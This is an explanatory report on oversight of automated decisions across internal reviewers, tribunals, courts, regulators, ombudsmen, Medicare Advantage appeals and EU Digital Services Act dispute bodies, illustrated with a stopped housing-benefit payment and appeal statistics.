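# Oversight of automated decisions by several review bodies

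## Who reviews an automated decision, and with what powers

Governments and companies use computer systems to decide, or help decide, who receives a benefit, a loan, an insurance payment or an online account. Someone harmed by such a decision can usually ask more than one body to review it. Suppose a city pays a woman housing benefit. Each month, a program the city bought from a software company scores every claim for fraud risk. One month her score crosses the threshold because a payroll database still lists a job she left in the spring, and her payments stop.

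She can ask the benefits office to look again. If an official there confirms the decision, she can appeal to a tribunal, an independent panel that hears such disputes, and after that (or sometimes instead) she can go to court. A data protection regulator could investigate how the city used her records. In the European Union, a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the EU AI Act on systems in use or on sale, might examine the software. An ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, could ask whether the city treated her fairly, and public auditors could ask whether the scoring program works well enough to justify its cost. The city, as the buyer, can enforce its contract with the company. If a review body is any body, inside or outside the organisation that made a decision, that can demand an account of it and judge it, then eight review bodies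 could be involved in this one stopped payment.

De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, asked ombudsman staff, civil-society groups and municipal officials to map who oversees Avola, a program that caseworkers in a Dutch city use to assess welfare claims. The city's public register of algorithms mentioned the municipal complaints procedure. The civil-society participants added the data protection authority, the AI Act's complaint route, the civil courts and the ombudsman. The officials added political bodies, from the aldermen up to the national parliament.

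### What counts as an automated decision

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes about a person or organisation, or that a person makes while largely following the system's output. The law often uses a narrower definition. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* reserves a set of safeguards for decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must tell that person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, these provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

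Much then depends on what counts as "meaningful" involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, interprets the word strictly in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) requires the person involved to understand the system's logic and limits, take account of the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. This must happen in every case, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or entering the data does not count either. An example of meaningful involvement is a personnel manager reviewing the clocking-in records before issuing a warning for lateness.

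The draft also narrows the word "decision". In the ICO's view, a system that only applies a rule someone set beforehand, such as refusing a certain type of payment card, makes no decision of its own. On that reading, the safeguards might not cover a program that cuts off everyone above a savings limit, but they would cover the fraud score in the example.

This report uses the broader definition because an official's signature is weak evidence that the official decided anything. A legal adviser in the Dutch study pointed out that the register stressed the caseworker's final say but left out caseworkers' working conditions. Those might include time pressure and a duty to justify in writing any departure from the software's recommendation. An official in that position may well sign nearly everything. If the payroll database is wrong, the woman loses her money whether or not an official signs,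 and she needs the same error corrected.

### Accountability as a relationship

Many people can examine a decision but have no power to act on it. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gives the standard account of what more accountability requires. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as "a relationship between an actor and a forum" in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

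This happens in three stages. In the example, the city first tells the tribunal why it stopped the payments and hands over the score and the data behind it. The tribunal then questions the city, perhaps about why nobody checked the payroll record with the claimant, and finally it rules. Bovens wrote "consequences" where others had written "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries have no formal power to punish but still often secure redress. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman or audit office can report to parliament, which presses the minister, who presses the agency. But Bovens does insist that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

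By this test, an algorithm register is not an accountability arrangement on its own, because publishing it does not give any particular forum the job of questioning the city. A legal duty may also fall short, at least for the claimant. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI governance in US states, distinguishes a duty that binds an agency from a right that an affected person can invoke. North Carolina's framework for responsible AI use directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, and expressly creates no enforceable right. Officials who ignore it may have to answer to their superiors, but a claimant who never got the notice cannot invoke the framework.

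Developers and operators, never the algorithm, are the actors who must answer to the people their systems affect, as Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue in *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (2023). In the example, the actor could still be the software company, the city or the official who signed the letter. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and observes that courts and administrative watchdogs often get round it by holding the whole organisation to account. The city is the actor when the tribunal questions it, and the forum when it demands an explanation from the company. *Accountability Capture* (2025), which applies Bovens's model to algorithmic systems, also allows for forums inside and outside an organisation.

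An agency that answers to several forums faces the problem of many eyes. The forums want different information and apply different criteria, so they are likely to reach different judgements about the same conduct. *Does Public Accountability Work?* (Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart, 2008) describes how this can lead to "accountability overload", in which an agency faces heavy demands on its time and contradictory criteria. The paper contrasts this with the older worry of an accountability deficit, in which those in power have too little obligation to explain themselves to anyone who can penalise them.

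The two-sided model also lacks any way to make the forum do its job. Metcalf and colleagues would add the public as a third party that can challenge both the regulator's judgement and the developer's conduct, usually in court. They concede that US courts are currently a poor place for such challenges, because claimants struggle to get documentation, to show standing (the right to bring the claim) and to have expert evidence admitted.

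### What each body can examine and order

Case-level review concerns one decision about one person. System-level review concerns the software, data and rules that produce many decisions. If an official corrects the woman's payroll record, she gets her money back, but other people's out-of-date records remain uncorrected. In the Dutch city, complaints went to the caseworker responsible for the case, and the city's own assessment of Avola gave no figure for its errors because the city considered them too marginal to count. De Troya and colleagues infer that the city may be handling complaints one by one, without anyone looking for a pattern. They base this on documents and interviews, not direct observation, but it seems plausible.

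In a merits review, the reviewer decides what the right decision is and can replace the original, so a tribunal can find that the woman qualifies and restore her benefit. A court reviewing legality decides only whether the decision-maker acted lawfully. It might find that the city gave her no proper reasons and set the decision aside. The city can then decide again, and if it gives proper reasons this time, it may lawfully stop the payments again.

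The table gives the usual position. National law varies, sometimes a good deal.

| Review body | What starts a review | Case or system | Standard | Does the finding bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reviewer | The person asks the organisation to reconsider | Case | Merits, under the organisation's own rules and the law | Yes, until an outside body changes it |
| Appeal body | The person appeals, normally within a deadline | Case | Merits | Usually, though a further appeal may be open |
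| Court | Someone with standing brings a claim | Mostly the case; a ruling against a rule or policy reaches the system | Often legality only | Yes |
| Regulator | A complaint, an incident report or the regulator's own initiative | Mostly the system | The statute it enforces | Usually, through orders and fines open to challenge in court |
| Ombudsman or auditor | A complaint (ombudsman); a work programme or a request from parliament (auditor) | Ombudsman: mostly the case. Auditor: the system | Fair treatment and good administration; lawful and effective spending | Usually not; others must act on the report |
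| Contracting authority (the public body that buys the system) | A contract check, a fault report or a renewal date | System | The contract | It binds the supplier as far as the contract allows |

The review body that can find a fault often lacks the power to order a repair. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), on US agencies that use AI, concedes that courts can check whether an agency produced its documents and followed its procedures, but not whether the documents are accurate or the procedures any good. Auditors are needed to check accuracy and quality. An agency's own auditors may lack independence or share the blind spots of the team they audit, so the article also looks to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal bodies for Congress, and to the agencies' inspectors general. Yet Bovens found that auditors usually cannot enforce what they recommend. A regulator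 with technical staff may be able both to inspect a system and to order changes to it, but such an order does not necessarily restore anyone's benefit.

### Shared and divided oversight

Oversight is shared when two or more bodies may rule on the same question, and divided when each rules on a different question about the same decision or system. The internal reviewer and the tribunal share a question because both ask whether the woman qualifies for housing benefit. Oversight is divided between the tribunal and the data protection regulator, which asks whether the city used her records lawfully. These terms apply to questions rather than to bodies, and the same regulator may well share the question about her records with a court.

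In *Functional Government in 3-D* (2013), Camacho and Glicksman, two American law professors, count two authorities as overlapping only if both their subjects and their functions intersect. A function is a task such as setting standards, gathering information or enforcing. An agency that writes standards for welfare software and an agency that hears complaints about it do not overlap, because they have the same subject but different functions. Camacho and Glicksman treat overlap as one of three dimensions along which lawmakers can arrange authority, each a matter of degree.

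The first dimension runs from centralised to decentralised. A single national tribunal for all benefit appeals would be centralised, while a separate panel in every city would be decentralised. Splitting power among several bodies at the same level also counts as decentralising, as when Congress divided the management of federal land among the National Park Service, the Forest Service and others. The second dimension is whether authority overlaps or is distinct. It overlaps when federal and state officials can both enforce the same pollution rules, and is distinct when a federal agency sets the standard and a state agency applies it to each permit. The third is how far bodies work together. US energy regulators must consider the views of wildlife agencies before they approve a new hydroelectric dam, which is a form of coordination, whereas two regulators who investigate the same company without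 communicating are acting independently.

People who reform government tend to confuse these. In 2012 President Obama proposed to merge six business and trade agencies into one department, in response to complaints that their work overlapped and lacked coordination. Camacho and Glicksman object that a merger only centralises. The new department would have had four divisions whose responsibilities still seemed to overlap. Similarly, moving an ombudsman and a regulator into one building would do little to help the woman in the example unless somebody also decided which of them answers which question and whether they have to talk to each other.

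### Why lawmakers create several bodies

Someone designing a system from scratch would probably not draw up the list of eight. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) collects explanations for why the US Congress creates so many agencies in the same field. Members of Congress sit on committees that each oversee particular agencies. They gain from winning new powers for their own agency, and can blame another member's agency when things go wrong. Splitting a power can also be a compromise. If one agency would set car emission limits too strictly for some lawmakers and another would set them too loosely for the rest, giving the job to both may lead to limits they can all accept.

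Lawmakers may also have more public-spirited motives. They may want several kinds of expertise, or want to make it harder for an industry to capture its regulator. Sometimes they separate functions so that the enforcer does not also act as judge. In the US, for example, one agency sets and enforces workplace safety standards, while a separate commission hears the cases against employers. The split between a benefits office and a tribunal serves the same purpose.

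Some of the overlap is accidental. Legislatures add powers year by year without foreseeing how they will interact, and courts can create an overlap long after a law is passed. In 2007 the US Supreme Court read the Clean Air Act as covering greenhouse gases, so the environmental regulator's authority over vehicle emissions potentially overlapped with the road safety agency's authority over fuel economy. Freeman and Rossi were writing about US federal agencies, and their explanation based on legislative committees probably applies poorly to countries where the government controls the legislature's agenda. Their explanations based on expertise, impartiality and accident apply well enough elsewhere. So does their point that overlap persists because agencies fight for their powers and their clients lobby to preserve them. Freeman and Rossi therefore put more hope in coordination, through consultation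 duties, agreements and joint rules, than in mergers.

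## Review inside the organisation that made the decision

The body that stopped a payment is usually the first to review it. An official may check the computer's output before the city acts on it, or reconsider the decision later because the claimant has objected. The steps are much the same in both cases. In the housing benefit example, the program gives a claim its fraud score, and a selection rule then determines whether a person will look at the claim. If so, an official opens a file, which might hold the score, the payroll record and the claimant's last form. The official then either confirms the stop or changes it. The result then goes into a log.

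Errors can get through at every step. If the rule does not select a claim for review, the letter goes out without anyone checking it. If the file contains only the outdated payroll record, even a careful official will probably confirm the stop. If the log contains only the word "confirmed", a later reviewer cannot tell whether the check took ten minutes or ten seconds. In its draft guidance, the ICO tells organisations to record what part the person played.

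### Which errors each selection rule misses

Organisations mostly select cases for review by confidence, by stakes, at random or on request. A confidence threshold sends a person every output that the system scores as uncertain, but it misses cases where the system is confident and wrong. The stopped payment may well be one of them, since a payroll database that lists a job would not lower the program's confidence score. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns against relying on such handovers. According to its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a system may detect high uncertainty and still proceed unless someone has built in a way to pass the case to a person. The EDPS would have a welfare system alert an official whenever income records conflict with what the claimant declared. That check would have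 caught the woman's case, provided she had told the city about leaving her job.

An organisation that selects decisions for review by their stakes might have an official check every decision to end a benefit, or every sum above a limit. This misses small errors, even if thousands of people lose a little each month. Someone must also decide what counts as small, and a sum that hardly matters to the city may buy a claimant's food for a week.

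A random sample is the best way to estimate how often the system is wrong, but it leaves most errors uncorrected. Suppose 2% of 100,000 daily decisions are wrong and officials check a random 2% of all decisions. Their sample will contain about 40 of the 2,000 wrong decisions. If they recognise all 40, they can estimate the error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points, but the other 1,960 wrong decisions will remain uncorrected. The EDPS adds that sampling normally happens after decisions have taken effect and can miss faults that affect a small group.

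Review on request happens only if the person affected asks for it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects that people must ask for help after the harm has happened, and that many have neither the means nor the knowledge to do so. Requests also reveal little about errors in the claimant's favour, because few people ask for a review when they are overpaid.

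*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates payment errors in the US food-benefit programme. It compares reviewing only the cases that an AI tool flags with a combined approach that keeps some ordinary review of the rest. If the tool flags 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reach the target with flagged cases alone and 25 with the combined approach. If it flags all of them, the figures are 21 and 27. The combined approach therefore brings more jurisdictions to the target with the 60% tool than reviewing flagged cases alone does with a tool that flags every error it could detect. This is because ordinary review can find errors that the tool never flagged, though the results rest on assumed rates of detection and correction.

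### How configuration changes what reviewers see

A fixed threshold can select very different cases depending on the system's configuration. In *Beyond accuracy*, published in November 2026, Yorke tested eight configurations of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, by having each sort the same 1,200 questions to the British Prime Minister into 21 policy topics. One configuration gave the model no worked examples, and another had it reason step by step before answering. Their accuracy, measured against human coders' labels, was almost identical, between 68.2% and 70.3%.

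Yorke then applied a hypothetical review rule to each configuration, sending any output with a score below 0.99 to a person. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the configuration. It flagged 36.0% of the default configuration's outputs, and accuracy among the rest was 83.6%, compared with 69.6% overall. From those figures, about 240 of that configuration's 365 or so errors would have reached a reviewer. The rule flagged only about 11 of the step-by-step configuration's outputs, so at least 365 of its roughly 378 errors would not have been reviewed. Accuracy among its unflagged outputs was 68.7%, practically the same as without the rule.

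The low figure calls for caution because the score came from one selected point in the model's output. When the model reasons first, that point may come before the final answer, and the score may then have little to do with confidence in the label. The experiment therefore does not establish that reasoning makes models overconfident, but it does show how an office could keep a threshold that looks strict and send almost nothing to its staff.

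A rule that sends people only the disputed cases would have had a different weakness, because it would have skipped all 908 questions on which the eight configurations agreed. On 191 of those, their shared label differed from the human coders', though some of the human labels may be wrong.

Yorke did not have anyone review the flagged outputs, so the experiment does not show how many errors a person would have corrected. It also covers only one model and one task, which was not a decision about anyone's benefits. Yorke then read 37 UK and EU documents on AI in public services and found that they call for competent human review but leave organisations important choices about how outputs reach the reviewer.

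### How many reviewers an organisation needs

If 2% of 100,000 daily decisions go to review, officials have 2,000 cases a day to review. At ten minutes each, these take about 333 hours. An office would need about 48 reviewers working seven hours each, before allowing for leave, training or meetings.

The office would need about 22 reviewers at the experiment's 0.9% flagging rate and about 977 at its 41.0% rate. If it has hired 48 and a new configuration starts flagging 41,000 cases a day, reviewers have roughly half a minute for each case. A manager might respond by lowering the threshold until the staff can handle the queue, and the budget would then determine which cases are reviewed.

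The ten-minute figure is a guess. A reviewer may be able to read the woman's file in that time, but could hardly phone her former employer.

### What the law requires of the human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises with safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Where an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces the former UK version of the article.

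The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that EU data protection authorities want to keep the prohibition in principle. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights group EDRi, an early compromise draft among member states dropped the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October, but Article 22 remains in force until they agree a text with the European Parliament.

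Erskine-Fox describes the UK reform as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The new safeguards in Article 22C, in force since 5 February 2026, include the right to obtain human intervention. The UK text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) specifies that the intervention comes from the organisation itself, so Article 22C alone does not entitle the woman to an outside reviewer. Stricter limits apply where a decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. For now the most detailed interpretation is the ICO's draft guidance, and in November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming".

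Both articles cover only decisions that are solely automated, so they do not apply if an official is meaningfully involved. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that this is true even where AI materially influenced the outcome. The woman would keep her ordinary appeal, and the city would keep its common-law duty to make reasonable inquiries, but she could no longer use Article 22C to demand that a person review the decision.

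The organisation that made a decision is usually the first to judge whether an official properly examined the case beforehand, and it has something to gain from finding that one did. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public bodies, notes that human review helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated and is also a compliance task in its own right. Green warns that laws covering only solely automated decisions may encourage agencies to add a rubber stamp. Some organisations probably misjudge their human involvement innocently. After speaking to 30 employers, the ICO concluded that many of those who automate recruitment were likely making solely automated decisions, and Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports that employers did not realise this. Such mistakes can be expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining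 automated decision-making*, links Uber's €825 million fine to Article 22.

### Whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

Internal review depends on the reviewer noticing when an output is wrong. Green surveyed 41 laws and policy documents that rely on human oversight of government algorithms and compared them with the research available in 2022. Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that people could not reliably provide the oversight that any of the documents relied on.

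The best-known problem is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. People miss a problem because the system raised no alert, or follow its advice despite contrary evidence. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. But people who do overrule the machine often do it badly, so a high rate of overrides does not prove that oversight is good. US judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, and in some places they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

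Green thinks the task is part of the difficulty. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions. Explanations may not help much. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Wrong recommendations with simple, easily read explanations made the clinicians' choices significantly less accurate.

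Reviewers may also have good reasons not to object. In Poland, job-centre advisers could override a program that sorted unemployed people into categories of support, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads and that local managers discouraged or even forbade overrides. In experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more inclined to follow a fair system than a biased one, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. In Spain, an audit found that police followed a domestic violence risk tool in 95% of cases. Because officers should agree with the tool whenever it is right, judging their review requires knowing how often they agreed when it was wrong.

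Some of the evidence is more encouraging. Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people reviewing court claims that a debtor has not contested. Reviewers had to check defined requirements, such as the debtor's address and the date of the last payment. With the assistant, which cited evidence for its answers, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. Errors about the balance owed fell by 62%.

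The kind of task may explain much of the difference. A reviewer can look up a citation, but a fraud score is a prediction, so there is nothing to look up. If so, the official in the housing benefit case would do better with a tool that showed the payroll record's date beside the date on the woman's form. Neither set of findings necessarily applies to a busy benefits office, though. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises empirical work on oversight for consisting largely of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

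An organisation can test its own reviewers. The EDPS describes software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray security scans at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught each one. A benefits office could similarly slip files with known errors into the queue to learn how often its officials confirm a wrong decision. It could also have officials record their own view before they see the system's score, which Green considers promising.

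### Making institutions justify the oversight they rely on

Green proposes to put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to publish a report explaining why an algorithm is suitable at all before using it in high-stakes decisions. The proposal would ban some uses outright. For the rest, suitability would depend on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous tests.

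If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it would also have to show that the oversight works. Developers would begin with laboratory experiments on ordinary people, then test the officials who will do the job, and the agency would monitor them after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could start. One of Green's models is the ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

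One objection to Green's proposal is that it would leave doubtful cases to people alone, even though Green cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and fairly than public servants. If unaided officials make more mistakes than officials with a mediocre tool, waiting for proof before using the tool also harms claimants. Green partly allows for this by accepting mostly automated decisions where the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. But people will disagree about how much discretion many benefit decisions need.

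Another objection is that the tests may not predict behaviour on the job. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier practice. Monitoring after launch is meant to catch such changes, but the agency is then reporting on itself. Public approval is a check on the agency's reporting only if the people approving understand the report, and Green concedes that how to get robust public participation is still an unsolved problem. The EDPS presents a related scheme that would publish the results of tests on human oversight and rotate the people who supervise it.

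Better training and design may make human review reliable enough to need fewer of these safeguards. Green calls this an open empirical question, but argues that even perfect reviewers would not make an unjust system acceptable and might make it harder to oppose.

The proposal is least helpful to someone whose case has already gone wrong. Even if a council approves a well-tested program with well-tested reviewers, the payroll database could still fail to record that a woman had left her job.

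## Independent appeal bodies for health insurance and social media

If an organisation's own staff keep confirming a wrong decision, the person harmed needs a reviewer from outside the organisation. In the United States, members of a Medicare Advantage health plan can appeal to as many as four outside bodies when their insurer refuses to cover care, and the insurer must cover it if it loses. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms, lets users take a dispute about a post or an account to a certified private body. That body can find that the platform was wrong but cannot force it to act.

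### The five stages of a Medicare Advantage appeal

Medicare is the US public health insurance for older people and some disabled people. More than half of its members are now in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. Almost all of these members need the insurer's approval in advance, called prior authorization, for some services. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, rarely requires this, though a trial called WISeR is now testing AI screening for a few more services.

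Suppose an 80-year-old man breaks his hip. His hospital wants to move him to a skilled nursing facility for a few weeks of nursing and physiotherapy, but his health plan refuses to cover it. He or his doctor can appeal. The time periods and dollar amounts below come from Medicare.gov's *Appeals in Medicare health plans* and a 2026 flow chart, *Medicare Managed Care (Part C – Medicare Advantage)*, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of Medicare.

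| Stage | Who decides | Time to file | Time to decide | Minimum sum at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconsideration | The plan itself | 65 days from the date on the refusal | 30 days for care not yet received, 60 for payment; 72 hours if urgent | None |
| 2. Independent review | A contractor working for Medicare | None, because the plan must forward the case | The same as stage 1 | None |
| 3. Hearing | An administrative law judge in the federal health department | 60 days | No statutory limit | $200 |
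| 4. Council review | The Medicare Appeals Council | 60 days | No statutory limit | None listed |
| 5. Judicial review | A federal district court | 60 days | None listed | $1,960 |

The man's appeal moves to the second stage automatically if his plan upholds any part of its refusal. The plan must then send the case file to the independent review entity, according to CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*. If the plan instead dismisses his appeal without deciding it, perhaps because it came too late, he would have to ask the entity for a review himself within 65 days.

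From the third stage on, the appellant must request each review. The judge considers the facts afresh and can hear the appellant testify, usually by phone or video. If the judge or the Council takes too long, the appellant can ask to move the case to the next stage.

The government, rather than the plan, chooses the outside reviewer. CMS's *Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE) Contract Award and Transition Notification* (2026) named C2C Innovative Solutions, which took over from Maximus on 1 May. The judges also work for the government. The plan therefore cannot withhold a contract from a reviewer who keeps ruling against it.

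The main burden on patients is delay. In fiscal year 2020, an appeal took an average of 1,430 days at the judge's stage, almost four years. HHS, the federal health department, puts the figure for 2026 at 69 days. That is still too long for a patient waiting in a hospital bed, whose realistic option is an urgent appeal, for which the plan and the review entity each have 72 hours.

### How many refusals people appeal

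In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests and refused 4.1 million of them (7.7%) in whole or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients and doctors appealed about 470,000 of the refusals (11.5%) and did not appeal the other 3.6 million. The plans reversed about 380,000 of the appealed refusals (80.7%) in whole or in part.

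Refusal and appeal rates vary widely among insurers. UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of requests, while Elevance refused 4.2%. People appealed 19.9% of refusals by CVS but only 1.6% of those by Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals.

Insurers now have to publish some of these figures, and the first batch covers 2025. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) averages the figures of the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers. On average, the insurers refused 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. These averages do not establish that refusals rose or reversals fell, because they leave out smaller insurers and urgent requests, and KFF weighted them by each insurer's membership, since insurers need only publish percentages.

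At the second stage, by contrast, the independent review entity received 165,000 appeals in 2022 and overturned just 3% of the refusals, down from 7.1% in 2016, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals for Denied Services or Treatments*. Many of these cases concerned office visits or extras such as dental care, so they are not just prior authorization appeals that failed at the first stage. At the third stage, judges ruled fully for the appellant in 27.5% of appeals in fiscal year 2024, according to *Decision Statistics* (2025) from OMHA, the office where the judges sit. OMHA's figures also cover traditional Medicare.

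Plans reverse themselves in four out of five appeals, yet the independent reviewer almost never disagrees with them. One possible explanation is that plans give up the cases they expect to lose. Medicare publishes star ratings of plans, and a plan's rating suffers when the independent reviewer overturns its refusals. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals may prefer to give in to the people who do appeal rather than risk its rating. It could then keep refusing everyone else.

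The other US insurance markets offer some support for this. Large insurers reversed 47% of appealed refusals in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. Neither market automatically sends upheld refusals to an outside reviewer. The markets differ in many other ways, but the review entity may well do most of its good through refusals that insurers reverse before they reach it.

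The 3% figure also has less flattering explanations. The review entity might defer to plans, or it might see the same incomplete files the plans saw. Plans may also have become better at applying Medicare's rules, as the Commonwealth Fund suggests.

Fines probably put little extra pressure on plans. CMS's audits for 2025 found recurring problems in how plans handle authorizations and appeals, but the American Hospital Association reports that penalties totaled only about $1.54 million, mostly for other failings.

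### What the data reveal about algorithms

Nobody outside the insurers can say how many of the 4.1 million refusals were automated. KFF mentions that insurers use AI to review requests and thinks technology partly explains why the median standard request gets an answer in about a day. But a program, a clerk with a checklist, or a doctor who signs whatever a program recommends could all answer that quickly.

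The best evidence concerns naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that decides requests on behalf of insurers. The Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, cites reporting by the news site STAT that naviHealth uses AI to examine people's care needs, a practice at issue in litigation against UnitedHealth. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests for skilled nursing facilities that 19 insurers received in June 2024. It found that naviHealth handled half of the requests and refused 14% of those, compared with 11% where insurers decided for themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed.

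The insurers reversed 95% of all appealed refusals of this kind. Since naviHealth issued more than half of the refusals, the reversal rate for everyone else must have been around 92%, assuming that people appealed at similar rates. So refusals from naviHealth, which is known to use AI, were reversed only slightly more often than the rest. Its higher refusal rate could be due to the software, differences in patients' health, or instructions from the insurers. The inspector general compared contractors, and the published findings do not separate decisions made with an algorithm from those made without one.

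The same review found that insurers and their contractors refused 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. Either a rule in a program or a policy that staff apply by hand could produce that gap.

CMS plans to collect a record of every request, starting with volunteers in late 2026 and extending to all plans in 2027. This will improve the data but probably not settle the matter. The draft form in CMS's *Service Level Data Collection for Initial Determinations and Appeals* (2025) has fields for whether an outside vendor took part, whether the insurer applied its own coverage criteria, and whether the reviewer was a physician or another health professional, but none for whether an algorithm was used. An insurer that built its own software could truthfully answer "no" to the vendor question, and the form would list a physician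 as the reviewer even if the doctor took only ten seconds to agree with the software.

### Three ways to contest a platform's decision

A social media platform might remove a post, suspend an account or leave up something that a user has reported. If it restricts a user's content or account, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires it to tell that user how to contest the decision.

Article 20 requires platforms to run a free internal complaint system that stays open to users for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the outcomes, and platforms may not decide complaints solely by automated means. Users have contested about 165 million decisions through these systems, and platforms reversed about 50 million of them, or 30%. Staff are unlikely to have studied 165 million complaints one by one, so Green's doubts about human oversight that exists mainly on paper apply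 here too.

Under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, a national regulator can certify an outside organisation as a dispute settlement body for up to five years, and can withdraw the certificate. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine, each covering different platforms, subjects and languages. A user can pick any body that covers the dispute. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and both sides must engage with it in good faith. Its decision does not bind the platform, but the user can also seek a binding judgment from a national court.

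Users usually pay little or nothing, because the platforms bear the costs. The bodies must be financially independent of the platforms, and their members' pay must not depend on who wins. A conflict of interest is still possible. If users choose the body and platforms pay for each dispute, a body with a reputation for siding with users could attract more business. Users would probably be even more wary of a body that depended on the platforms' goodwill.

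Even so, these bodies see very few cases. Platforms left around 115 million contested decisions in place, while the dispute bodies that have published reports list tens of thousands of cases. The periods do not match exactly, but clearly fewer than one in a thousand of those decisions went to outside review.

### What Appeals Centre Europe decided

One of the nine bodies is Appeals Centre Europe, which the Irish regulator certified. It takes disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It first checks that a dispute is within its remit, then asks the platform for the disputed post, or for the last post that led to a suspension. Its staff judge whether the platform followed its own policies, with reference to human rights. They do not rule on whether content is illegal.

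In one case, TikTok suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech. Appeals Centre Europe found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group. It recommended that TikTok restore the post and remove the penalty from the account, and TikTok did so.

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. Its *Transparency Report* gives the outcomes of some 10,300 decisions, which took 65 days on average. In the 2,907 of these cases where the centre saw the content, it disagreed with the platform in 1,714 (59%) and agreed in 1,193. This is some evidence against the worry that a body which depends on users for its business will always side with them.

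The 59% is an average across different types of decision. The centre disagreed with platforms in 63% of cases about content they had left up, 52% of cases about content they had removed, and 35% of cases about account suspensions. The last figure is based on fewer than 150 cases.

In the other 7,378 cases (72% of the total), the platform supplied nothing to review. After 30 days the centre can issue a default decision in the user's favour. Most of these cases involved suspended accounts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, faced more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended accounts and provided the content in fewer than 100.

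If the default decisions counted as ordinary wins, users would have won 88% of the time. But a default decision contains no finding on whether the user broke the rules, and the platform can ignore it, so someone locked out of an account may get a favourable ruling without regaining access. The centre says it gets messages from frustrated users every week.

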